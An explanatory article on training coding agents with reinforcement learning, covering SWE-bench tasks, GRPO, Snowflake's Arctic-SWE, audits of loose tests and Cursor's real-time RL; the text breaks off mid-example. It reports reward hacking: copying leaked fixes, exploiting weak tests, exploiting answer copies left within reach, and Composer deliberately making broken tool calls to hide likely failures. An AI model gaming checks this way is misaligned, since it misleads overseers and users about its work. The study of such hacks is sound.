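# Reinforcement learning on real-world coding environments: automating software engineering and its safety problems

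## How a coding agent is trained by reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning (RL) on real-world coding environments trains language models to do software engineering. The model gets a working copy of a software project and a task, usually to fix a reported bug. It searches the project, edits files and runs programs, and when it has finished, an automatic check scores the result. The training procedure then changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. AI laboratories and makers of programming tools favour this method because, once the tasks and checks exist, nobody has to demonstrate the work or mark it by hand. Relying on automatic checks also causes the safety problems, because training strengthens whatever behaviour passes the check, and the check covers only part of what people want when they ask for a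 bug to be fixed.

A coding agent is a language model that works in a software project in this way, over many steps. Its environment is everything that responds to its actions: the repository (the project's files and their history), the operating system, and the tools. A task consists of an instruction, a starting state, and a grader. The grader is whatever turns a finished attempt into a score, usually a suite of tests. A rollout is one complete attempt, from the prompt to the final state of the code. The harness is the software that carries out the model's tool calls and passes the results back.

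### From a finished bug fix to a task

In most tasks, the agent has to redo work that a programmer has already done. On GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source software, users report problems as issues. Developers respond with pull requests, which are proposed code changes that reviewers check before a maintainer merges them. In *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark from these issues and pull requests, and many training sets have since copied its form. They collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and also changed the project's test files. (A test is a short program that runs part of the project and compares the output with the expected result.) For each remaining pull request, they ran the new tests before and after applying the rest of the change and kept it only if at least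 one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 problems.

*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes a current version of the procedure. The team's software splits a merged change into a fix patch and a test patch, restores the repository to its state before the fix, and packs it into a container, an isolated system with everything the project needs to run. A script in the container returns pass or fail. The team accepts the script only if it returns fail with the test patch alone and pass once the human fix is added.

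Such a task has two kinds of tests. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and must pass after the agent's edit, which is the evidence that the bug is gone. Pass-to-pass tests already pass on the old code and must still pass after the edit, which is the evidence that it broke nothing else. In SWE-bench, a median of 51 tests per problem check existing behaviour, but only 40% of the problems have more than one fail-to-pass test, so for the other 60% a single test determines whether the bug counts as fixed.

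One SWE-bench problem concerns Sphinx, a program that generates documentation. According to the issue, Sphinx formats a section headed "Other Parameters" wrongly when a certain setting is on. A model that Jimenez and colleagues had trained found the right function and changed it, but the new code behaved as if the setting were always on. The patch failed because one of the tests builds the documentation with the setting off.

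### One training step

In training, the agent starts from the old commit (a saved state of the repository) with the text of the issue as its prompt. Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025), in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, gave their agent ordinary shell commands, search tools, a command that replaces a range of lines in a file, and a command to submit. At each turn the model writes one command, the harness runs it in the container and adds the output to the history, and the model uses that history to write the next command. In one rollout, the agent might search for the function that the issue names, write a small script that reproduces the bug, edit the code, run the project's existing tests, edit again, and submit. In the SWE-bench format, the agent is given only the issue and the code, and the tests from the original pull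 request stay hidden.

After the agent submits its work, the grader runs the hidden tests on the edited code. Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) describes a training run that the company carried out with a group called Agentica. The reward in that run was 1 if a selection of both kinds of test passed within five minutes, and 0 if any of them failed or time ran out. The agent received no partial credit and no comments on its code.

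A language model samples its output at random, so it may do well on a task in one attempt and badly in the next. Training makes use of this variation by running each task several times. Together AI ran eight rollouts of each of 64 tasks per step, using 512 containers at once. The training procedure updates the weights only after these rollouts, and the next step uses the updated model.

### Eight rollouts, two passes

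The update needs a number for each rollout that tells it how strongly to encourage or discourage what the model did. An older method, PPO, trains a second model to estimate that number. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek introduced in its work on mathematical reasoning and later used at larger scale for its R1 model, compares the rollouts of one task with each other instead:

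advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If two of eight rollouts pass, the mean reward is 2/8, or 0.25. The squared distances from the mean average 0.1875, so the standard deviation is the square root of that, about 0.433. Each pass has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, about +1.73, and each failure has an advantage of (0 − 0.25)/0.433, about −0.58. The update applies each rollout's advantage to every token (word fragment) the model wrote in it, which makes the tokens of the two passing rollouts more likely and those of the six failures less likely.

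*OR Else* (2026) points out that the exact values depend on convention. Dividing by seven instead of eight when computing the standard deviation gives +1.62 for passes and −0.54 for failures. Some variants don't divide by the standard deviation at all. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) describes one, called Dr. GRPO, in which the passes in this example get +0.75 and the failures −0.25. Together AI also trained without the standard deviation, arguing that it distorts the weight of easy and hard problems.

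For pass/fail rewards, the formula depends only on q, the share of rollouts that pass, and *Token Hidden Reward* (2025) writes it in this form. A pass gets √((1 − q)/q), so successes move the weights more when they are rarer. A lone pass among eight rollouts gets +2.65, while each of seven passes among eight gets +0.38.

If all eight rollouts fail or all eight pass, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is 0. (A small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) The group has used eight containers and the model has learned nothing from it. Golubev and colleagues dropped such rollouts from the update, and later in their run they also removed tasks that the agent had never solved or already solved about two times in three. Together AI tried two other collections of tasks and got little improvement from them, often because no rollout in a group succeeded. Difficulty may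 be only part of the reason. When the Qwen Team sorted a set of tasks by how often a model solved them, the never-solved ones contained a much larger share of badly made tasks, with unclear instructions or tests that did not match the instructions.

Giving a whole rollout a single reward is also crude because, as Golubev and colleagues note, a reward spread over thousands of tokens cannot pick out the few actions that mattered. Together AI describes agents that solved the problem in the first ten steps and then changed random files. If the tests still pass, training reinforces the random changes as well. The company responded by excluding from the update any rollout that hit a limit on time, length or steps, so that only deliberate submissions earned a reward. Golubev and colleagues advise caution with that kind of filter because the overlong rollouts in their runs were often ones where the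 agent was stuck in a loop, and excluding them means the agent is never penalized for looping.

### When one of the passes is a cheat

Suppose the two passing rollouts reached their score in different ways. In one, the agent found the faulty condition and corrected it. In the other, it found a copy of the original fix in a part of the repository's history that should have been deleted, and pasted it in. Both score 1, and the formula depends only on the scores, so both get +1.73 and the update reinforces copying as strongly as debugging. If the honest attempt had failed, the copied fix would have been the only pass and would have got +2.65, the largest advantage a pass can have in a group of eight. Training therefore reinforces cheating most strongly on tasks that are too hard for the model to solve honestly.

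In everyday use, reward hacking means that an agent earns a high score without doing what the task was meant to require. *Multi-Reward Hacking* uses a formal definition from Skalse and colleagues, which describes a pair of rewards rather than an agent's behavior. The pair consists of the proxy reward used in training and the true reward that the designers care about. It is hackable if switching from one possible policy (a way of behaving) to another can raise the average proxy reward while lowering the average true reward.

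Definitions of reward hacking vary. The Qwen Team treats it as a special case of the false positive, a wrong solution that passes the tests. An ordinary false positive occurs because the tests are too thin, whereas a hack occurs when the agent exploits a leak, for instance by fetching the real fix from the internet. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) uses the term more broadly, for any wrong answer that the grader accepts. The narrower definition is closer to what people worry about, but the distinction doesn't affect the weight update, since every false positive scores 1.

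Moya and colleagues analyze what happens when training continues on a grader with such gaps. Let p be the share of attempts that the grader accepts and q the share of accepted attempts that are hacks. Training raises p, but the share of attempts that are correct, p(1 − q), can fall. If p rises from 25% to 50% while q rises from 20% to 70%, the reward doubles, but correct solutions drop from 20% of attempts to 15%.

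In their analysis, whether q grows depends on two terms. The first is never negative, because hacks contribute to the update in proportion to their share of the accepted attempts. The more hacks there are, the more the update reinforces them, other things equal. The second term measures whether the changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour hacks over correct answers. It is negative when those changes favour correct answers over hacks, and if it is negative enough, q falls. The Qwen Team makes a less conditional claim, calling reward hacking "an inevitable consequence" of sustained optimization towards an imperfect objective, but the conditional result seems better supported. An exploitable grader makes hacking possible, and how fast it spreads depends on the model and the tasks.

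Moya and colleagues also prove that the complete record of a training run, including every attempt, score and gradient, has the same statistical distribution whether the accepted answers are all correct or some are hacks, because the training procedure never uses correctness. No monitor that relies only on the grader's verdicts can therefore be guaranteed to find the hacks. The proof is for the worst case, where any division of answers into right and wrong that fits the verdicts is possible. Someone who reads a rollout and sees the agent rewriting a test file can rule out many of these divisions, but only by adding information the grader did not supply, which Moya and colleagues call an audit. In their experiment with a language model, reward rose while correctness fell, and a correction based on audits of some of the answers reversed the trend.

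### Why code, and what the tests leave out

Code suits reinforcement learning because a computer can check a patch by running tests, which usually give the same result each time, whereas an essay needs a reader to judge it. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi et al., 2026), a survey of more than 50 papers, recommends execution as the main reward wherever a project has tests to run. Training data is also plentiful. The dataset in *SWE-RL* (Wei, Duchenne et al., 2025) contained about 11 million pull requests after the public GitHub record was filtered.

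Running the checks takes fewer resources than human review, though Masud and colleagues class bug fixing in whole repositories as a resource-intensive case. The results can also be unreliable. Some tests give different results on the same code because they call an outside service or depend on rounding. Golubev and colleagues ran test suites 50 times to find and remove these tests, and with their other filters cut a public collection of 21,336 tasks to 7,249. The Qwen Team found tasks whose tests had nothing to do with the stated problem, and others whose tests passed only if the output reproduced a typing error from the original code, so an agent that corrected the error would score 0.

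Even sound tests measure a program's behaviour only on the inputs they include. Masud and colleagues note that a program can meet its functional requirements and still lack qualities such as security, efficiency and readability. When Jimenez and colleagues read a small sample of model-written patches, they found primitive code that ignored the libraries and conventions of the surrounding project, whereas many of the human fixes also improved the structure of the code and prevented later problems. A pass/fail test suite doesn't reward that extra work. It also doesn't reward an agent for admitting that it can't solve the task. A wrong patch and no patch both score 0, and Golubev and colleagues observe that this encourages an agent to submit something, however unlikely it is to be right.

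Test rewards can also produce good habits that nobody specified. Together AI reports that during training its agent began to think through edge cases and look for existing tests that its change might break. The evidence is a handful of examples. The second habit is also largely expected, since breaking a pass-to-pass test directly lowers the reward.

### The first training runs, 2023 to 2025

When SWE-bench appeared in October 2023, the best model tested, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the problems. It received the issue and some files that a search program had picked out, then wrote a patch without running anything, so it was not working as an agent. The benchmark came with 19,000 more examples for training, but these had no environments for running the code, so a model could do little with them except imitate the human patches.

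*Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) supplied training environments in the form of 2,438 executable tasks from 11 Python repositories. Getting old versions of the projects to run took about 200 hours of human work, and the containers fill 6 terabytes. The main training method was still a form of imitation. The team had two stronger commercial models attempt tasks, kept 491 rollouts that passed the tests, and trained a model with 32 billion parameters (weights) to reproduce them. The training used no failed attempts, so the model had no examples of what to avoid. Its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 7.0% to 20.6%. This benchmark is a subset of 500 SWE-bench problems that human reviewers had checked, though later reviewers still found faults in it.

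In February 2025, Wei and colleagues at Meta avoided the need for environments by not running the code during training. Their reward is the textual similarity between the model's patch and the human one, a number between 0 and 1 computed by a standard Python function, or −1 if the answer is in the wrong format. This makes millions of pull requests usable, but a correct fix written differently from the human's scores low, and a near-copy broken by a single wrong character scores high. The model also wrote its whole patch in one go, without being able to try anything out. It reached 41.0% on SWE-bench Verified, but for each problem the system generated 500 patches and used tests to choose the one to submit.

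Golubev and colleagues, at the cloud company Nebius, trained a coding agent over many turns using real test results. They started from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which solved only 11% of SWE-bench Verified, largely because it got the format of its commands wrong. Training it to imitate 6,548 of its own successful rollouts raised the score to 20%. RL with ten rollouts per task, using a refinement of GRPO, then raised it to 39%. They used no stronger model as a teacher. On newer problems kept out of training, the score rose from 14.5% to 35.0%, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain the gain.

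DeepSWE, published in July 2025, skipped the imitation stage. Together AI and Agentica took Qwen3-32B, a model that already reasoned at length before answering, and trained it by RL alone on about 4,500 tasks for six days on 64 Nvidia H100 processors. Its average single-attempt score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 23% to 42%. The team also tried starting from versions of the model that had first been trained to imitate Anthropic's Claude, but those did not improve after 100 rounds of RL. Newer runs, including the one that produced Arctic-SWE, a small model trained on real bug fixes, are now a better guide to what the method can do.

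## Arctic-SWE: a small model trained on real bug fixes

In October 2026, the research group at Snowflake, a cloud data company, published Arctic-SWE, a system for training coding agents by RL. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used it to train Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, open models from the Chinese company Alibaba with 4 and 9 billion parameters. A reference run of 500 updates took about 70 hours on one machine with eight Nvidia B200 processors. By comparison, DeepSWE's run took six days on 64 older processors.

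Liu and colleagues trained Arctic-SWE with existing algorithms. They argue that a new method or dataset can look good merely because researchers compared it with a badly tuned baseline. They therefore got an ordinary training run working properly before studying what better data would add.

### Learning 160 tasks and keeping them

Researchers who train models by imitation routinely check for bugs by training on a few examples and seeing whether the model memorizes them. Long agent tasks had no equivalent, so Liu and colleagues made one from 160 tasks in R2E-Gym, a public collection of tasks built from real code changes. Qwen3.5-4B had solved each task at least once in four attempts, so a working training pipeline should raise its success rate on them to nearly 100% and keep it there.

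Two public training recipes, adapted to the model and the tasks, each reached about 70% before falling. The Prime-RL recipe collapsed by epoch 11 (an epoch is one pass through the 160 tasks). The SkyRL recipe fell from 70% to 36% within two updates, as the share of rollouts ending in a submission dropped from 96% to 61%, and then recovered. Neither recipe was running with the model its developers had tuned it for, so these failures are stronger evidence of how fragile such recipes are when moved than of how well they work in their original setup.

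This matters for larger runs because forgetting can limit the success rate however long training lasts. In a simple model, the agent learns unsolved tasks at rate g and forgets solved ones at rate d. Its success rate then settles at g/(g + d), which is 80% if g is four times d. If such solvable tasks make up half of a full dataset, forgetting lowers average reward by 10 points. Liu and colleagues conclude that neither more data nor a larger model removes this limit. That holds only if the forgetting rate stays roughly the same, and their later comparison of the 4B and 9B models suggests that a larger model can forget less.

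### Bad turns that earned a reward

The first repairs were to the harness. Many harnesses respond to a garbled command with a hint and let the model try again. This is useful for customers but harmful in training, because every token in a successful rollout gets the same advantage. If the agent goes on to fix the bug, the update also reinforces the garbled command.

Liu and colleagues changed the rules so that a malformed tool call, a repeated call or an exhausted budget ended the rollout immediately with a reward of zero. The agent also had to submit its work explicitly. Under these rules, the success rate rose steadily to a plateau of 74.5%, but at epoch 42 it began to collapse and formatting errors appeared.

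The remaining errors were getting through the parser, the program that converts the model's text into a command. Parsers tend to repair malformed text instead of rejecting it. When the team ran 13 deliberately malformed turns through the training code of four public frameworks (10 turns for SkyRL), each framework still executed more than half of them. Sometimes the repair changed the command. When a call gave the same parameter twice, the parsers kept the last value, so the harness deleted a directory where the first value would only have listed the files. The team's new rule let 6 of the 13 through because it checked the command after parsing.

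They therefore added a check on the raw tokens, which rejected all 13. Training no longer collapsed, but the success rate stayed around 80%, peaking at 87.3%.

### Why asynchronous training changes what the model learns from

In synchronous RL, the trainer waits for all rollouts to finish, updates the weights, and sends them to the servers that generate the next batch. Most of the hardware sits idle while the slowest agent finishes. Asynchronous RL avoids this wait by letting the servers keep generating during the update. New weights then arrive in the middle of a rollout, so a single rollout may contain turns written by both older and newer versions of the model.

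The trainer therefore learns from behaviour that the current model might no longer produce. The usual correction multiplies each token's contribution by a ratio, which is the probability the current model gives the token divided by the probability it had when a server generated it. If those probabilities are 0.1 and 0.2, the ratio is 0.5 and the token counts half as much. Liu and colleagues ignore tokens with a ratio above 2. These make up about one in 100,000 tokens, but their ratios can exceed 500. They also discard rollouts generated by a model too many versions behind the current one.

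This correction works only if the recorded probabilities are right, and here they were slightly off. Qwen3.5 has an internal state that it updates at every token. The servers stored this state at lower numerical precision than the trainer did, and the rounding errors added up over a long rollout, so the two programs computed different probabilities even with identical weights. Storing the state at higher precision cut the team's measure of this mismatch from about 0.0003 to 0.00012 without slowing generation. The servers also cached calculations about the earlier part of a rollout. Each weight update made these out of date, so the team had the servers recompute them every time.

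The largest practical fault was that the system tied each rollout to one of six servers without regard to load. At one point, one server had 186 requests while the others had eight. Because the trainer can't compare a group of rollouts until all of them have finished, a single slow one could make the whole group too old to use. Server load therefore affected which tasks the model learned from. Sending each group to the least busy server cut discarded rollouts from 27 to 0.8 per update and the time per update from 22 to 11.6 minutes.

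With all the repairs in place, the model solved 93.0% of attempts over epochs 100–150 and 95.8% over epochs 200–230. The system repairs were not enough on their own, since the Prime-RL recipe and the version with only the stricter reward rules still collapsed when rerun with them. Liu and colleagues also mention a rerun with the raw-token check that stayed below 60%, but how that rerun differed from the successful run is unclear. Most of their comparisons use one run per setting, so the exact plateaus may not repeat.

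### Scores, and how much the data added

For the full run, the team used 3,606 R2E-Gym tasks with their original issue texts and tests. In the first 127 updates, about half of the attempts were in groups where all eight attempts at a task had the same result, and the model learns nothing from such groups. The system therefore stopped using a task once all eight attempts succeeded, or after all eight failed three rounds in a row.

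The table gives the percentage of problems solved in a single attempt, averaged over four attempts. The Verified scores cover the 483 problems that the team could grade in its containers, which had no network access. SWE-bench Pro is a harder benchmark with 731 problems, and the table includes two versions of it.

| Model and training | Verified | Pro v1 | Pro v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, before RL | 47.4 | 25.0 | 37.9 |
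| 4B, repaired recipe, original R2E-Gym tasks | 62.0 | 38.3 | 60.5 |
| 4B, repaired recipe, audited tasks | 65.0 | 38.3 | 59.7 |
| 9B, before RL | 56.2 | 31.9 | 48.8 |
| 9B, repaired recipe, audited and strengthened tasks | 65.7 | 39.6 | 70.2 |

Training on the original tasks accounts for 14.6 of the 17.6 points the 4B model gained on Verified and for its entire gain on Pro. The other three points came with the second run, which used the audited tasks, including some from two further collections. Those three points may overstate the benefit of the audited tasks, because the second run also changed a few other settings and the team used Verified to choose which version of the model to report and its sampling settings. Pro is the cleaner test because the team didn't use it to make those choices.

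The 9B result is harder to interpret. In its announcement, Snowflake attributes the result to the same 7,500 audited tasks used to train the 4B model, but according to the paper's appendix, the reported 9B model trained on 12,389 tasks, with two other settings changed. A 9B model trained exactly like the 4B peaked at 63.8% on Verified, about the same as the 4B, although the 9B had started almost nine points higher.

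FrogNano, a concurrent project, started from the same 4B model and generated new tasks during training. It reached 61.5% on Verified with a budget of 256,000 rollouts, while Liu and colleagues reached 62.0% after 43,520. The two projects used different harnesses and limits, but FrogNano still scored 60.4% when Liu and colleagues tested it in their own set-up, so the scores seem roughly comparable.

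Early scores can be misleading. In one variant, which penalized long rollouts, the 4B model reached 60.0% on Verified at update 250 but had fallen to 20.3% by update 350.

### Training tasks that accept a wrong fix

Liu and colleagues point out that the standard fail-then-pass check runs a task's tests on only two versions of the code, the old one and the human fix. It can't show whether a patch that leaves the bug in place would also pass.

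The initial set had 21,099 tasks from R2E-Gym and two newer collections, SWE-rebench V2 and Scale-SWE, of which 17,861 passed the standard check. For each task that passed, an agent running on Qwen3.8-27B received the issue, the human fix, the tests and a shell. It wrote patches that a competent programmer might try from the issue alone, such as a shortcut or a fix for only the reported case, and scored them with the same scorer that computes the training reward. For 5,351 tasks (30%), the agent found a wrong patch that got full marks.

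One task, from the hardware design library Amaranth, was to rename the class `EnumMeta` to `EnumType`, as Python had done. The agent added one line making the new name an alias for the old class. The class kept its old name, but all 20 tests passed because they essentially check that the new name can be imported. Another task, from the image library Pillow, involves a function that should invert black-and-white images. The only relevant test calls the function and ignores the result, so a patch that returned the image unchanged scored 1.

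The agent also wrote correct patches that differed from the human fix, and it judged the tests too strict on 3,143 tasks (17.6%). In one of these tasks, a command's help text left out an option. Adding the option to the text solved the user's problem but scored 0, because the original function printed the text and the test required the function to return it.

The 30% figure could be too low or too high. It could be too low because it counts only tasks where the agent found a passing shortcut, and the agent may have missed shortcuts in other tasks. It could be too high because a language model decided which patches were wrong, and the published examples are that model's own accounts of what it ran. Training on the tasks gives better evidence that the label is meaningful.

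Liu and colleagues kept 7,500 tasks in which the issue, tests and human fix agreed, after rewriting 1,233 of the issues to mention behaviour that the tests required. They trained one model on these tasks and another on 7,500 tasks with the same mix of sources, drawn mostly from those the agent had rejected. Snowflake reports that the model trained on the first set scored 1.3 to 7.5 points higher at each of the five checkpoints.

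In a second experiment, the agent strengthened the loose tests on 4,909 of the 5,351 tasks, adding checks that the issue or the project's public behaviour justified. The team then trained two models on the same 4,889 tasks, one with the old tests and one with the new. The model trained with the stronger tests scored 59.1% on Verified after 200 steps, while the other never got above 55.5% in 350 steps. This is the most convincing result in the audit because the two training setups differed only in their tests.

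The model trained with stronger tests also did worse on its own training tasks. By step 250 it had solved 29.0% of them in all eight attempts, compared with 40.9% for the model trained with the original tests. Snowflake goes too far in calling the gap "mastery that was never real", because the two models had learned from different rewards and were no longer attempting the tasks in the same way. To measure false mastery, the team would have had to run one model's patches through both sets of tests.

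### Two ways to get more tasks

SWE-rebench V2, one of the three audited collections, provides more tasks by automating the original SWE-bench method across 20 programming languages, though it still depends on pull requests and existing tests. A panel of language models screens the tasks for seven warning signs, such as tests that check for names that don't appear in the issue. Liu and colleagues observe that the warning signs about tests cover only tests that are too strict, not ones that are too lenient. Of the 6,584 tasks they took from the collection, 1,776 (27%) passed their audit.

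The collection is useful for imitation as well as RL. In *Open-SWE-Traces*, Ahmad and Ludwig (2026) had larger models attempt its tasks, then trained 30-billion-parameter models on the recorded attempts. Their best model solved 61.7% of SWE-bench Verified and 36.8% of SWE-bench Pro, close to the scores Liu and colleagues got by training a 4-billion-parameter model with RL. The starting models were of different generations, so these results don't show which method is better.

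*CodeMidas* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, builds tasks from finished codebases without using their development history. An agent picks a piece of functionality, deletes its core, and writes a description of what the missing part should do. Another agent runs the original code on many inputs and turns the outputs into tests. The code with the deletion must fail these tests in two fresh containers, and the original must pass them in four. Further agents look for leftover copies of the deleted code, and a reviewing agent reads four attempted solutions to check whether its judgment matches the test results. Finally, the team keeps only tasks that a strong model sometimes solves and sometimes fails.

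This produced 5,545 tasks from 3,185 codebases in 23 languages. The reference solutions have a median length of 142 changed lines, so the tasks are usually closer to building a feature than to fixing a faulty condition. Training Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 on them with GRPO, the group-comparison method, raised its score on Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, from 63.7% to 72.2%. On ProgramBench, where an agent writes whole programs, the share of tasks with at least 95% of tests passing rose from 4.5% to 21.5%.

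Ye and colleagues also found that 3,000 filtered tasks worked better than about 8,000 uncleaned, unfiltered ones on all three evaluations they compared, which agrees with Snowflake's audit. However, the larger set had gone through none of the quality-control stages, so we can't tell from this comparison which stage mattered. On SWE-bench Pro, even the full filtered set led the unfiltered one by only 0.59 points.

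### Scoring single steps

Even with better tasks, each rollout gets only one reward, so useful and useless actions get equal credit. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that a software project, unlike most real situations, can be restored exactly to an earlier state. After a rollout ends, the system selects up to four steps, favouring file edits and steps where the model was uncertain. It restores the project to each of those points, has the model choose a different action, and lets it continue to the end. The advantage of the original step is the original rollout's reward minus the alternative rollout's reward.

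In a rollout that passed, an edit gets +1 if the alternative to it leads to failure, and 0 if the alternative also passes, because the edit then made no difference to the result. The random late edits that Together AI observed would usually get 0 if the system had picked those steps. A single comparison is noisy because the alternative may fail due to an unrelated mistake later.

Li and colleagues trained a 14B model on 24,000 rollouts and reached 41.7% on Verified, compared with 36.4% for a standard method. The replays increased the run from 188 processor-hours to 321. The standard method reached only 36.7% when run for the same length of time, so the extra computing doesn't explain the gain. In a smaller experiment, their method led by 1.4 points when replays took twice as much processor time and was slightly behind when they took four times as much. Their method also needs projects that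 behave identically each time they run, and many don't.

### From small models to frontier training

Small models improve with RL partly because they learn to operate their tools. In NVIDIA's *Two-Stage SWE RL for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking*, a first stage that mainly corrected the format of tool calls raised the score on Verified from 23.6% to 30.4%. A second stage, which trained on complete tasks, raised it to only 31.2% at the best checkpoint. Frontier models already use their tools reliably, so we can't infer from a 15-point rise on a 4B model how much the same training would improve them.

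The 4B model also got worse late in training, while the 9B model, trained on the same tasks with the same settings, lost almost nothing. The 4B's score on Verified fell from 64.2% at step 250 to 55.6% at step 450, but its training reward, which counted every retired task as still solved, hardly moved. When Liu and colleagues retested a sample of those tasks, the 4B's average reward had dropped from about 0.95 at step 350 to 0.85 at step 500, partly because it was again producing malformed output. The researchers suspect that the smaller model lacked the capacity to retain old tasks while learning new ones, but they tested only these two sizes.

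Other problems may grow with capability. When the team left copies of the answers within reach, a 27B model exploited them far more readily than the 9B model did. Loose tests could also become a bigger problem with stronger models, which are better at finding whatever passes, though nobody has measured this in the Arctic-SWE runs. Very long training can also have side effects. *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* (Baronio, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a run at Cognition, a company that makes coding agents, on infrastructure that allowed about a hundred times more computing than before. The unfinished model scored 11% higher than its predecessor on SWE-bench Pro, but it had also begun to overthink and to check its own work excessively. Paying users notice these habits quickly, but benchmark scores don't measure them.

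## Cursor's Composer: training on the reactions of live users

Cursor makes a code editor with built-in coding agents, so it can see what programmers do with an agent's work soon after they get it. It uses these reactions to train Composer, its own coding model, launched in October 2025. Cursor says it scaled up RL more than twentyfold for Composer 1.5. Composer 2 added a long period of further training on code before RL. Composer 2 and its successor, Composer 2.5, start from Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Kimi K2.5 has a trillion parameters, about 30 billion of which are active at a time.

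Cursor trains Composer in two stages. The first is RL in simulated projects, much like the training runs described so far. In the second, which Cursor calls real-time RL, the rollouts are customers' sessions with the deployed model, and the reward comes from how those customers behave.

### Copying the product

Lee Robinson of Cursor explained the simulated stage in a 2025 conference talk, AI Engineer's *Building Cursor Composer*. The agent has about ten tools for tasks such as reading and editing files, searching the codebase and running terminal commands. In training, these tools use the same format and return the same kind of response as in the product. Each rollout runs on a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. The infrastructure for this is the same one Cursor was building to run customers' agents in the cloud.

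In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, a podcast interview, Composer 2's research lead Federico Cassano divides an environment into the harness, the operating system and the reward. The harness is easy to move, but the operating system is hard to copy. If the task is to change a database's structure, for example, the agent needs a running database to test the change. Cassano says ordinary containers don't reproduce this well, so Cursor built its own virtual machine system, which must handle requests for 100,000 machines at once.

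Robinson's evidence that the copying is worth the trouble comes from semantic search, a tool that finds code by meaning instead of exact wording. With it, Composer did 23.5% better (in relative terms) on a test of questions about codebases. Nearly every model improved, but Composer's gain was especially large, and Robinson thinks this is because Composer had practised with the tool during training. That is plausible, though comparing different models can't separate the effect of practice from their other differences.

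Cursor has said less about the reward, and Cassano declined to describe it in the interview. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the simulated stage rewarded brief and elegant output as well as success.

### Why the person is harder to copy

*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, argues for training on live users because a simulated project never quite matches the situation in which customers use the model, and the largest difference is the customer. A good simulation can reproduce a computer's responses to commands because they follow fixed rules. Customers are harder to simulate, since they may leave half of the request unsaid, change their mind after seeing the first version, or object to a change for reasons that appear nowhere in the code. A developer could train another model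 to play the customer, but the agent would then adapt to that model's mistakes about what customers want, a problem that real sessions avoid.

This is a good argument for learning from real sessions, but it only concerns the environment. In real-time RL, the customer is also the source of the reward. Cursor records the customer's messages, edits and deletions and must convert them into a score, and that conversion can be wrong even when the session is real.

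Live sessions also can't replace the simulated stage. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, the company that supplied much of Composer's infrastructure, explains in the same interview that a simulation can run 16 or 128 attempts from one prompt, whereas a live customer provides only one. GRPO can't learn from a single rollout because it has no others to compare it with. Real-time RL therefore needs another point of comparison, and Cursor has not published the one it uses. With only one attempt, it is also hard to tell whether the model did badly or the request was difficult, which is one reason real-time RL needs such large batches.

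Mistakes also matter more in live sessions, because they waste a customer's time rather than just some processor time. And as Cassano notes, people won't use a bad model, so it gets no feedback to learn from. Cursor therefore first trains Composer in simulation to reason and use its tools, and releases it to customers only once it is good enough.

### A new model every five hours

Each cycle of real-time RL starts with the current checkpoint, which is a saved version of the model's weights. Cursor collects billions of tokens from customers' sessions with it. Software in the editor records how people respond, and software on Cursor's servers turns those responses into rewards. The training system uses these rewards to update the weights, producing a new checkpoint. Cursor runs this checkpoint through a set of tests, including its own benchmark, CursorBench, to see whether anything has become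 much worse. If the results are good, it deploys the checkpoint and starts collecting again. The cycle takes about five hours, so customers may get several versions of Composer in one day.

The speed matters because Jackson and colleagues want the data to come from the model they are training, or a nearly identical one, which researchers call on-policy data. Suppose customers dislike a checkpoint's habit of rewriting comments, and one update removes most of the habit. If the next few updates still used the old sessions, they would keep pushing against the habit, and the model might stop editing comments even when asked to. Arctic-SWE used some outdated data to gain speed. Cursor instead waits for fresh data, which Cassano says leaves processors idle for long periods.

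Frequent releases also mean that any fault the tests miss reaches customers within hours. The final check can catch only the faults its tests cover, and those tests measure work on prepared problems. Cursor started training on live sessions because of this same limitation.

### What the A/B test measured

Jackson and colleagues report one set of results, from an A/B test of Composer 1.5. In an A/B test, a company gives different versions of a product to different users and compares the outcomes. Cursor ran this test on customers using Auto, the setting in which Cursor chooses the model for them.

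| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edit persists in the codebase | +2.28% |
| Customer sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% |

All three measures improved, but the first two only slightly. If the percentages are relative and 80 of every 100 edits persisted before, about 82 would persist afterwards. Cursor gives no starting levels, sample sizes or margins of error, so it's hard to say how much customers gained. The test still shows that live feedback can improve these measures without an obvious loss elsewhere in the table.

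Users' reactions don't directly measure whether the code got better. A user may keep an edit because it is right, or because it is nearly right and fixing it would take too long. Many users keep code they have not read. Good code can also be deleted, for instance when the team drops the feature it belonged to. A very disappointed user may write an angry reply, but may also close the session or switch to another company's model without complaining, and the missing complaint would then count as an improvement.

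The description of real-time RL suggests that Cursor trains on signals close to the ones in the table. If so, we'd expect them to improve whenever the training system works. Evidence about quality would have to come from a measure outside the reward, such as independent reviewers comparing the code from both versions.

### Broken tool calls as a way out

Jackson and colleagues describe two reward hacks that appeared during this training. One exploited Cursor's practice of cleaning the data by discarding examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make broken calls deliberately on tasks where it was likely to fail, so those failures never counted against it.

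A hypothetical example shows why this increases the model's reward. Suppose the reward is +1 for a satisfied customer and −1 for a dissatisfied one. If the model succeeds on 20% of hard requests, an honest attempt at one gets an average reward of 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6. If it succeeds on 80% of easy requests, the average is +0.6.

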